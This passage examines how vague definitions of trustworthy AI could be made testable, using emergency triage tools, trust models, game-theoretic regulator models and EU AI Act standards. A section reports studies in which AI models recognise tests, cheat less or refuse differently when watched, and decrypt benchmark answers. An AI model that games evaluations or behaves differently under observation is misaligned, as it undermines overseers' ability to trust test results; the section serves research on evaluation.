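A less ambitious claim needs much less evidence. Nurses in that study undertriaged 36.7% of these patients. Seven such patients in a row without a miss are enough to show with 95% confidence that a tool does better, because 0.633⁷ is about 0.04. The comparison only holds if the tool faces similar patients and the same definition of undertriage, and seven patients would still be too few to justify buying it. A report that the tool made no mistakes in testing could describe either test, even though the two support very different claims.

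### The inputs that the policy texts leave open

The calculation needs four inputs: the event that counts as a failure, the tolerated failure rate, the confidence level and the population the test cases come from. The European, OECD, NIST and ISO/IEC definitions of trustworthy AI specify none of them.

The number of failures depends on how failure is defined. In California, undertriaged heart-attack patients lost almost no time. Each of them counts as a failure if failure means a wrong classification, but hardly any do if it means a harmful delay. NIST's reference to a specific intended use helps a little, but "sorting patients by urgency" fits both definitions.

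The lists don't give a tolerated error rate even where their wording calls for one. The European expert group left developers to decide how many inaccurate predictions were unacceptable. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but the providers choose these themselves.

A confidence level is the easiest of the four to forget. If a regulation requires a triage tool to catch 95% of urgent patients in a test on 1,000 of them, but sets no confidence level, a tool whose true rate is only 94% would pass about one time in ten by luck. To be 95% confident that a tool's true rate is at least 95%, the regulator would have to fail any tool that missed more than 38 of the 1,000 patients, rather than more than 50. ISO/IEC's definition requires trustworthiness to be verifiable with objective evidence,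 but it contains no standard for how strong that evidence must be.

A test result for all patients may be weak evidence about any particular group of them. If a tenth of the 2,995 urgent patients are children, the test contains about 300 children. That supports the claim that the tool misses fewer than 1 child in 100, which is ten times weaker than the claim for patients overall. The AI Act requires data that sufficiently represent the people the provider intends the system to be used on, but it does not set a number of cases for each group.

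It would be unreasonable to expect a law that covers both triage and recruitment to set a single rate. But without a set rate, one supplier can test its tool on 59 urgent patients and another on 2,995, and both can honestly report that their tool missed none. A buyer who sees only the word "trustworthy" cannot tell which tool is supported by fifty times as much evidence.

### What a single number hides

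Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote their 2000 paper partly against Gambetta. They deny that trust is only a subjective probability. But they concede to the economist Oliver Williamson, who wanted to drop the word "trust" from the study of commerce, that if trust were only that, the word would be redundant and people might as well talk about risk.

One of their examples is Mr Brown, an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. To judge the risk that the boy will assault her, Mr Brown asks his son about the boy's character, upbringing and morals rather than asking for a probability. A theory that starts with the probability cannot explain why these questions are relevant and the colour of the boy's car is not. The beta model has this weakness because it relies only on counts of outcomes, and Mr Brown has no outcomes to count.

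They also argue that equal degrees of trust can require different remedies, depending on whether the tool or its circumstances are at fault.

The natural reply is to keep more than one count. Suppose six of tool B's nine misses happened because nobody had entered the patient's blood pressure, and the tool caught 89 of the 92 patients with complete records. The expected probability of a complete record is then 93/100, and the expected reliability with a complete record is 90/94, or about 0.96. The hospital now knows it can remove most of the misses by improving data entry, without changing the tool. A single number is therefore inadequate, but the probabilistic approach can still meet the objection, because all these figures are probabilities.

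This still leaves a role for Castelfranchi and Falcone's account. Before anyone could count the cases in which blood pressure was missing, someone had to suspect that it mattered, and that suspicion came from an idea of how the tool works. An auditor who only has to pass or fail the tool as the department uses it can work with the total, but the hospital's managers need the breakdown to decide what to do about the misses.

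### Test cases that differ from later cases

A count of past outcomes predicts future ones only if the cases are alike. Suppose a tool catches 99% of urgent patients with typical symptoms and 80% of those without. On a test set in which 90% of the urgent patients have typical symptoms, it will catch about 97%. In a department where only 60% do, it will catch about 91%. The hospital can correct for this by weighting the two rates by its own mix of patients, but only for differences that someone has measured. If the supplier never recorded whether symptoms were typical, the hospital has no separate rates to weight.

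Trustees can also change over time, so Jøsang and Ismail weight outcomes by age, using a "forgetting factor" λ between 0 and 1. The latest outcome has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. All outcomes count equally when λ = 1, and only the latest counts when λ = 0.

With forgetting, the weights can never add up to more than 1/(1 − λ), however long the record. With λ = 0.99, the trustor never has more than 100 cases' worth of evidence, so uncertainty never falls below about 0.02, and no run of successes can support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000. To hold 2,995 cases' worth, λ must be above 0.9996. The faster a system changes, the weaker the claims its record can support. Gradual forgetting also suits people better than software. A seller's habits may drift, but a supplier can replace a triage model overnight, and the hospital may then learn very little from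 the old record until someone tests the new version.

### Models that recognise a test

Weighting and forgetting both assume that the trustee behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. The honest sales were poor evidence of how the sellers would behave when cheating paid so much better.

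Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of interactions from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. Their scores for telling the two apart (AUC, where guessing would score 0.5) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat the results as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, assuming that the models answered honestly.

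Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model's written answers don't reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose weights are public. In every one, a simple statistical probe of the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary conversations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it knew about the test. The models were hardly more likely to mention the test on prompts that the probe scored as most test-like than on other prompts.

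A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. The evidence on this is mixed, and some of it is preliminary. The clearest case of a model behaving better under test comes from a quick experiment by the forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Given an opportunity to cheat on a task, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative. Because such measurements are expensive, it tested only this one added line, picked from an earlier experiment as the most "telling" change to the prompt.

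In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, on long tasks where an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one moving them in opposite directions. The models' behavior seems to have depended more on what they inferred the testers wanted than on their awareness of being tested.

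The direction of the effect can also depend on the model. According to the 2026 forum post *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its answer made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same message made qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the review in its reasoning. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* offers an explanation for both patterns: a model that detects a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

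The differences between models' behaviour in and out of tests go in both directions, so evaluators can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. Developers also don't always publish what evaluators would need to make a correction for a particular model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis linked an internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. On cheema's reading, the report gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

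Some evaluators have responded by discounting their own tests. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains why it withheld the full results of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in similar real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. Tests of ability can also fail this way. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can find hard-to-locate information.

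*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently. This is a good reason not to infer bad faith just because a model recognises a test. But the paper's detailed analysis of behaviour covers a single model, and the link could be weak on average but strong in the model a hospital buys.

In the beta model, a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test has one success rate for tests and another for ordinary use, and recognised test cases inform the trustor only about the first. Suppose a triage tool built on a language model catches all 2,995 urgent patients in its test, but recognises nine in ten of the cases as test cases and is more careful with those. Only the other 300 or so show its ordinary behaviour, and they support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100. If it recognises every case,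 the test supports no claim about ordinary use, although the formula still gives an uncertainty of 0.0007. This is because subjective logic calculates uncertainty from the number of outcomes the trustor has seen and assumes they are all relevant.

Hospitals are better placed than most to deal with this. A conventional triage tool that computes a score from age, pulse and blood pressure receives the same numbers from an old record as from a new patient, so it cannot treat the two differently. A language model that reads the nurses' notes might tell them apart by details such as an old date or an oddly tidy description. For such a tool, the hospital would want to compare test results with results in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track that gap directly. Evidence from real use also avoids the problem of the tool recognizing a test, at least if the tool doesn't respond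 to signs of monitoring, but patients are exposed to the tool's misses while the hospital gathers that evidence.

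## Trust as a choice in a game between users, developers and regulators

Game-theoretic models of trust include what the trustee stands to gain by cheating. A count of past outcomes, such as the good ratings of the men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay, leaves this out. In these models, people trust if they expect to benefit, given what the other party is likely to do, and the other party keeps or abuses that trust depending on which benefits it more.

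### When trust pays

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, written in the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman compares placing trust to placing a bet. In his example, a Norwegian shipowner phoned the London merchant bank Hambros because he needed £200,000 within half an hour. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without it. The bank's manager arranged the payment in minutes, without a contract. He knew exactly how much the bank could lose and had a rougher idea of what it might gain in later business. The main unknown was whether the shipowner would repay.

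Let *P* be the chance that the trustee behaves well, *G* the trustor's gain in that case, and *L* the loss otherwise. Trusting pays if

*P* × *G* > (1 − *P*) × *L*, or equivalently *P* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If the shipowner's later business was worth £10,000 to Hambros, for example, the bank needed a *P* above 200/210, or about 0.95. According to Coleman, trustors look for information to move their estimate of *P* well above or below this threshold, so they can be surer of the decision.

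Castelfranchi and Falcone's nurse makes the same comparison, using her degree of trust *D* in place of *P*. But Coleman, like most game theorists, uses "trust" for the act of putting something at another party's disposal, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude.

### The trust game

Coleman's rule takes *P* as given. In 1990, the economist David Kreps published a game in which the trustee also chooses how to act. Suppose a hospital decides whether to buy a triage tool, and the supplier then decides whether to maintain it. Without a sale, both get 0. If the hospital buys the tool and the supplier maintains it, each gains 1. If the supplier neglects it, the supplier gains 2 because it saves money, and the hospital loses 1.

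A supplier that cares only about its own payoff will neglect the tool, because it gets 2 from neglecting it and 1 from maintaining it. The hospital can predict this, so it doesn't buy. Both end up with 0, although both would have preferred a sale and a well-maintained tool.

People are often more trusting than this. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave 32 pairs of students $10 each. The first player could send any part of the money to an anonymous partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to send back. Players who cared only about money would send nothing. According to EconPort's summary, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and they sent $5.16 on average. Of the 28 partners who were sent more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and 12 gave back more than the first player had sent.

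The senders lost about 50 cents each on average, so by Coleman's rule they should have kept their money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that many later experiments replicated this loss. Neither confusion about the rules nor a taste for gambling explains why people send money. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) reports that people trust even when they clearly understand how to maximise their payoff, and that many of them would turn down an equivalent lottery.

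Berg and colleagues then showed new pairs a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. First players sent only 20 cents more on average, but their partners returned more, so first players now gained $1.10. The evidence that repayments differed is fairly weak (significant only at the 10% level). If the difference is real, information about past conduct affected the people who received trust more than the people who gave it.

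### Trustworthiness out of self-interest

Russell Hardin, who expressed trust as "A trusts B to do X", also explained why B would do it. In his theory of "encapsulated interest", I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue. Wanting that gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the theory from Hardin's 2002 book.

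The supplier in Kreps's game has no such reason, because the game ends after one sale. Suppose instead that the hospital renews its contract with probability *w* each year, but never renews after neglect. A supplier that always maintains the tool can expect to earn 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *w*). A supplier that neglects it earns 2 once, so maintenance earns more if 1/(1 − *w*) > 2, which requires *w* to be above 0.5. A hospital that will probably renew and one that is about to close could use the same tool, but only the first can rely on the supplier's self-interest to keep it maintained.

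Hardin's theory cannot explain why 12 partners in the experiment gave back more than the first player had sent, since they were anonymous and had no relationship to continue. Critics of the theory think moral character explains some trustworthiness, and these partners seem to be an example. But just as many partners kept nearly everything, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on character alone.

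For AI, a more serious limit is that the patient has no relationship with the supplier. The supplier wants the hospital's next contract, so it has a reason to care about patients only to the extent that the hospital notices what happens to them and cares. Regulators are supposed to give the supplier a reason when the hospital does not.

### Adding a regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations. Each user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or does neither. Each developer either follows the safety rules or ignores them. Each regulator either enforces the rules or avoids the effort of doing so.

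The table gives the payoffs when the user trusts. The values come from one set of the paper's simulations, except for ε, which scales the user's benefit when the AI is unsafe. Here ε is set to −4 for illustration, so an unsafe system harms the user four times as much as a safe one benefits them.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
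| Safe | Enforces | *b* = 4 | *s* − *c* = 3.5 | *f* − *k* = 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | *b* = 4 | *s* − *c* = 3.5 | *f* = 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | ε*b* = −16 | *s* − *u* = 2.5 | *f* − *k* − *v* = 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | ε*b* = −16 | *s* = 4 | *f* = 4 |

The developer earns *s* from a sale, pays *c* for safety, and loses *u* if a regulator punishes it. The regulator receives funding *f* when people adopt AI, and pays *k* to enforce the rules and *v* more to punish an offender. If the user does not trust, nobody earns anything, but safe developers still pay *c* and enforcing regulators still pay *k*.

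People in the model compare themselves with a random member of their own group and tend to copy that member if they are doing better, rather than calculating a best move. In the simulations this tendency is mild, and someone who sees a peer earning 4 more copies them about 60% of the time.

Let *y* be the share of developers who follow the rules. Users gain from trusting if

*y* + ε(1 − *y*) > 0

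With ε = −4, *y* must be above 0.8, which is Coleman's threshold for a gain of 4 and a loss of 16. If ε is positive, even unsafe AI is better than none, so users gain from adopting AI whatever developers do.

Developers gain from safety if *u* × *x* × *z* > *c*, where *x* is the share of users who trust and *z* is the share of regulators who enforce. With these numbers, *x* × *z* must be above one third. If no regulators enforce, developers don't gain from safety, however large the penalty is.

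The regulators are the weak point. Compared with doing nothing, enforcement changes a regulator's payoff by

−*k* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

which is always negative. In the table, the regulator earns 4 without enforcing and at most 3.5 with it. Enforcement would help to make AI safe and so encourage adoption, which pays for regulators, but users cannot tell a diligent regulator from a lazy one, and both receive the same funding. So regulators stop enforcing and developers drop safety. Users then leave if unsafe AI is harmful, or go on using it if it is merely less useful.

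This argument fits competing audit firms better than a single national authority, which might lose funding if its neglect discouraged people from using AI. Alalawi and colleagues are partly thinking of cases where governments delegate enforcement to private, profit-seeking auditors.

### Rewarding regulators, or letting users see their record

One remedy is a reward *r* for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. Enforcement then changes the regulator's payoff by *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*) − *k*. If all users trust, *r* − *v* is 1.5 and *k* is 0.5, enforcement raises the regulator's payoff only when more than a third of developers are unsafe, because otherwise the regulator catches too few of them to offset *k*.

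In some of the simulations, this produces an endless cycle in which regulators start to enforce, developers become safe, regulators stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again. Compliance fluctuates around two thirds, which is too low for users who need 0.8, so a reward of this size works only if unsafe AI is not too harmful. Alalawi and colleagues also list universal trust and safety without enforcement as a stable outcome when unsafe AI is harmful and penalties exceed the cost of safety. That contradicts their equation, because a developer who faces no enforcement saves *c* by dropping safety.

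The other remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and refuse any system whose regulator does not enforce the rules. Such a regulator then gets no funding. If all developers are safe, enforcement changes a regulator's payoff by *x* × *f* − *k*, or 4*x* − 0.5, which is positive when *x*, the share of users who trust in this conditional way, exceeds one in eight. Unlike the reward, this incentive remains when developers behave well. Trust, safety and enforcement can therefore last together, provided that *u* exceeds *c* and *f* exceeds *k*.

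Users who can see the record still need to know the same thing about developers, because they gain from trusting only if *y* is above 0.8. But users' access to the record changes how regulators behave, which in turn changes how developers behave.

In the simulations with cheap enforcement, visible records led to trust and safe AI at every level of reward. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement to 5, above a regulator's entire funding of 4, trust never developed if unsafe AI was harmful. If unsafe AI was still somewhat useful, visible records reduced adoption because users avoided systems that would have brought them some benefit.

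### Trust as checking less often

Several of the same researchers object in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) that such models confuse trust with adoption, since a nurse can use a triage tool and still check every classification. They instead define trust as reduced monitoring. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) had earlier examined, in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, how often players cooperate with and without trust-based strategies as the payoff lost to checking increases. Both sides had the same options and payoffs in that game, whereas Bashir and colleagues give users and developers different ones.

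In their model, the user deals with the same developer for several rounds. The table shows the average payoff per round for each of the five user strategies, calculated from their formulas for ten rounds. Each check lowers the user's payoff by 0.5, safe AI raises it by 4, and unsafe AI lowers it by 0.8.

| Strategy | What the user does | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
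| Always adopt | Uses the system and never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never adopt | Stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tries the system, checks every round, and keeps using it only while it is safe | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Trust after good conduct | Starts with tit-for-tat; after three safe rounds in a row, checks only a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Distrust after bad conduct | Starts with tit-for-tat; after three unsafe rounds in a row, stays away and checks only a quarter of the time | 3.50 | −0.32 |

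Regulators do not appear as players. Their work enters as a penalty, which an unsafe developer pays whenever somebody adopts its system.

Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts their systems. This is stable if unsafe AI is harmful.
- Developers are unsafe and everyone adopts anyway. This is stable if unsafe AI is still useful and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
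- Developers are safe and everyone adopts. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

They conclude that safe adoption needs both a penalty above the cost of safety and users who are able to check at least occasionally. But their stability result shows that the penalty alone can sustain safe adoption once it exists. Checking matters for reaching safe adoption, because a harmful, distrusted technology can also remain harmful and distrusted, however large the penalty.

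Checking by users can temporarily replace the penalty. Suppose the penalty is only 0.1 and safety costs 0.5. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from users who never check, but only 0.39 from users who check, because they leave after the first round. If everyone is willing to adopt, safety remains the better choice as long as about one user in nine still checks.

Users who check developers help protect everyone else, but while developers are safe, a user who checks occasionally earns 3.76 and one who never checks earns 4.00. Users therefore gradually stop checking, and once too few still check, developers drop safety. A penalty of 1 for unsafe developers would prevent this, because an unsafe developer would then earn only 3.0 even from users who never check.

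In simulations with the low penalty, nearly all developers became safe when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1 both safety and adoption collapsed. Bashir and colleagues also ran the simulations with agents that learn from their own payoffs instead of copying others. With these agents, safety persisted at higher costs. In a version where they experimented more, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, but when they learned faster, every developer was unsafe at 1.5. Under both methods safety is lost when checking costs too much, but the results don't tell a policymaker how high the cost can go before that happens.

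Defining trust as reduced monitoring lets anyone measure it by watching what users do. The definition also fits human oversight better than Ferrario's account, in which trust begins only when monitoring ends, because a nurse can trust a tool to a degree while still checking a quarter of its classifications. But a nurse may check rarely because she is confident in the tool or because the waiting room is full, and the definition doesn't distinguish between these reasons. In the simulations, users who never check become more common, at least for a time, as checking becomes more burdensome, and it seems wrong to call that an increase in trust.

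### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, described the payoffs of the game with rewarded regulators to language models and had them play the user, the developer and the regulator. They used GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others, both released in 2024 and now well behind the leading models.

The most important remedy, letting users act on the regulator's record, had opposite effects with the two language models. In single-round games, it made GPT-4o's players trust and comply more, but it moved Mistral Large's players towards no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement, even where enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly and the original model predicts success. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively and then cooperated less, while cooperation among Mistral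 Large's players fell and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mixed the payoffs with attitudes to regulation from their training data. Since the answer depended on which company's model they used, the games are poor evidence about how people would respond to visible records. The games also give a reason not to use language models in place of the public when testing a policy.

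### What fines, audits and transparency add

No one has yet tested these predictions on real developers and regulators. Alalawi, Bashir and their colleagues got their results from equations or simulations, using payoffs they chose themselves. They also assume that everyone within a group faces the same payoffs, that anyone may meet anyone, and that developers are either safe or unsafe. In their models, users cannot choose between competing products, and developers cannot move to a country with weaker rules. The models can show which incentives would be enough for trust and safety under these conditions, but not how common either will be.

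Even so, these models show a gap in the policy definitions. The European, OECD, NIST and ISO/IEC texts mostly describe a system's characteristics, whereas in these models trustworthiness depends on what the developer gains by keeping the system safe. Suppose two suppliers sell a hospital identical triage tools, but only one would lose money by neglecting the next update. Both tools meet a list of characteristics equally well today, but the hospital has more reason to expect good service next year from the supplier that would lose money. Of the items common to all four lists, only accountability directly concerns this incentive, and none of the lists specifies how large the consequences of failure must be.

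The models are also incomplete, because they don't define "safe". They assume that developers who follow the rules always produce AI that benefits the user, so they can't represent a supplier with excellent incentives but poor engineers, whose tool complies with every rule but misses torn aortas. The policy lists at least specify what the rules should cover.

Fines come closest to supplying one of the models' variables. A developer is deterred by the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If skipping safety work saves a supplier €500,000 and the fine is €10 million, the fine deters only if authorities catch more than one such supplier in twenty. A law can set the fine, but the chance of paying it depends on how many regulators enforce the law, and in the model of Alalawi and colleagues, regulators have no reason to enforce it. The AI Act's duties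 for emergency triage systems apply only from December 2027, so until then the expected penalty for breaching them is zero.

Audits raise the chance of detection if the auditor has a reason to look hard. When providers assess their own systems, as the Act allows for many high-risk uses, the developer does part of the regulator's job but gains nothing by finding its own violations. An outside auditor's incentives depend on who chooses and pays it, and on what it loses by being wrong. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who risk only their reputation for good judgement, from guarantors such as Hambros, which owed an Amsterdam bank £200,000 whether or not a shipowner repaid. A certifier that had to compensate patients for a bad certificate would be a guarantor, and a hospital would have more reason to rely on its certificates.

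Transparency about an AI system could make it easier for users to check, as Bashir and colleagues recommend, and information about regulators could let users base their trust on how well regulators do their work. Alalawi and colleagues propose a public register of AI models, so that users can see which evaluation belongs to which system, and suggest that evaluators publish their test plans in advance. The four policy lists ask for transparency about AI systems and those who build and use them, but not about regulators' performance.

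Making documents easy to obtain does not necessarily make a tool's safety easy to check. In the model of Bashir and colleagues, one check reveals whether the developer was safe. A nurse who looks up one patient's outcome learns far less, because showing that a tool rarely misses anyone can take hundreds of cases. No nurse can check that many, and a small hospital might need years. Hospitals could pool their records or pay someone to test the tool for all of them, so that each takes on only a fraction of the work or the expense. A hospital that contributed nothing could still benefit from the results, just as users who never check benefit from those who do.

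## How the policy lists are turned into measurements and checks

Hospitals testing a triage tool have to decide what to measure and which result counts as a pass. Operationalizing a word such as "trustworthy" means making both decisions and describing a method that another tester could repeat. European and American bodies have done part of this work.

### The European self-assessment list

In July 2020, the expert group behind the European guidelines published the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI). More than 350 organisations and individuals had helped pilot an earlier version. Developers answer questions under each of the group's seven requirements, and an online tool plots the results on a chart and gives recommendations.

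Most of the questions are about what the developer has done. Under accuracy, for example, a supplier reports whether its data are representative and up to date, whether it monitors and documents accuracy, and whether it tells users what accuracy to expect. A supplier whose triage tool misses four in ten torn aortas could answer yes to all of these if it keeps good records and tells users the miss rate. A supplier with an excellent tool but poor records would have to answer no to the question about monitoring and documentation.

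The group meant ALTAI to help developers find problems in their own work, not to certify products. Questions about procedure also suit a requirement such as redress, which depends on whether a patient's family has a way to complain. But the chart shows how developers describe their own procedures, so a hospital can't use it to find out which of two tools is better at triage.

### What the AI Act fixes

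The AI Act turned several of the group's requirements into duties for providers of high-risk systems. The table shows how far each duty specifies what to measure and what result is good enough.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks, and test the system | The provider chooses | The provider chooses |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Minimum contents for remote biometric identification only | None |
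| Transparency (Article 13) | Give the organisation using the system clear instructions, including its accuracy and limits | None | None |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the system | None | Two people must confirm a biometric match |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate level" and declare the accuracy | The provider chooses | None |

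None of these duties sets a minimum accuracy for any system. The few numbers in this part of the Act concern procedure. Providers must keep logs for at least six months. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric system, which identifies people at a distance, two people must normally confirm it. Article 12 also lists what the logs of such a system must contain, including the database it searched and the people who verified the result, but it has no such list for a triage tool.

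*Article 15* requires providers to declare an accuracy figure, and the metric they used, in the system's instructions. If a provider declares that its tool catches 94% of torn aortas, a hospital can test that claim. But the provider could declare a single AUC for all illnesses together, which would tell the hospital little about torn aortas. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators knew these were missing.

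Robustness is even less definite. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requirements for resilience against disruptions to performance. To measure resilience, a tester needs a normal level of performance, a disruption and a maximum acceptable drop. Suppose a tool identifies 95% of urgent patients when their records are complete and 85% when their blood pressure is missing. Article 15 of the Act mentions errors, faults and attacks as disruptions, but it doesn't say whether a ten-point drop is too much. For errors and faults, it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which gives an auditor no pass mark.

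*Article 9* requires providers to set their metrics and thresholds before testing, so an auditor can at least check the dates and catch a provider that chose its thresholds after seeing the results. Providers must also test the system before it goes on sale and show that it performs consistently for its intended purpose.

Legislators deliberately left out metrics and thresholds. The European Commission explains, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about EU institutions), that since 1985 EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. Any metrics and thresholds should therefore be in those standards.

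### A trustworthiness standard about logging

Among these standards, "AI trustworthiness framework" has the most promising title, and the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally planned something close to what it suggests. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, describes a document with requirements for the "characteristics of trustworthiness of AI systems" and a method for adapting them to specific stakeholders, domains or applications. Such a method could have supplied the trustor and the context, which the policy lists omit.

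The committee then split the work into three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging. Its scope no longer mentions characteristics of trustworthiness or specific stakeholders, and it applies to every sector. The German catalogue entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the new title, "Part 1: Logging", but still has the abstract of the abandoned plan.

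The public preview of the draft defines 26 terms, including "event", "harm", "hazard" and "traceability", but not "trust" or "trustworthiness". The drafters took the definition of "performance" from the AI Act, where it means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and that purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. These definitions come close to supplying a task and a context. However, the provider writes the intended purpose, so it reflects the nurse's or patient's expectations only if the provider includes them.

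Logs still matter for trust because they make a system traceable. The draft explains traceability as the ability to reconstruct from a system's logs whether it was operating as the version that went on sale and within its intended purpose. If a supplier replaces its triage model, the hospital should be able to find out from the log that its certificate describes the earlier model.

The draft also turns a vague legal word into something an auditor can check. Article 12 requires traceability that is "appropriate to the intended purpose". Under the draft, a provider works out the appropriate level by answering questions about each hazardous situation, including whether the harm would be irreversible. If it would be, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Death from an undiagnosed torn aorta is irreversible, so an auditor could show that a supplier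 failed this requirement if it deleted its logs before anyone could connect a death to the tool.

In the draft, an event can also be an expected change that does not happen, such as a blood pressure reading that never arrives. Logging the missing reading would help a hospital tell whether an urgent patient was missed because of poor data entry or because of the tool. But a tool can log everything correctly and still make poor decisions. The preview has no rule on how many urgent patients a tool may miss, and a logging standard is not the right place for one.

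### The other standards and who writes them

Part 1 went to CEN's members for comment on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue lists its publication date as 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for triage tools take effect. Part 3, on human oversight, followed as a draft on 7 August, according to DIN. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed Part 2, on transparency, as still in development in July. An international standard on logging is further along, having reached its final draft by June, as Smith reports in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

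The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. As of October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. That standard governs how a supplier organises its work, so a supplier could follow it and still sell a mediocre tool.

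CEN's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is more directly about harm. According to the German engineering association VDE, providers following the draft should first make the design safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information and training for users. An auditor can check whether a provider followed this order, but the provider itself still assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

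Judging by their titles, the planned standards on accuracy cover how to measure it. One is for computer vision, another for language processing, and a third for classification, which would include triage. A common method would stop suppliers from reporting different measures, such as an AUC from one and a catch rate from another, but it would not set a minimum accuracy for a triage tool.

Whoever fills these gaps will have considerable power. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission describes standard-setting as private, "market driven and consensus-based". It can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law's requirements, but it may not interfere in the technical content.

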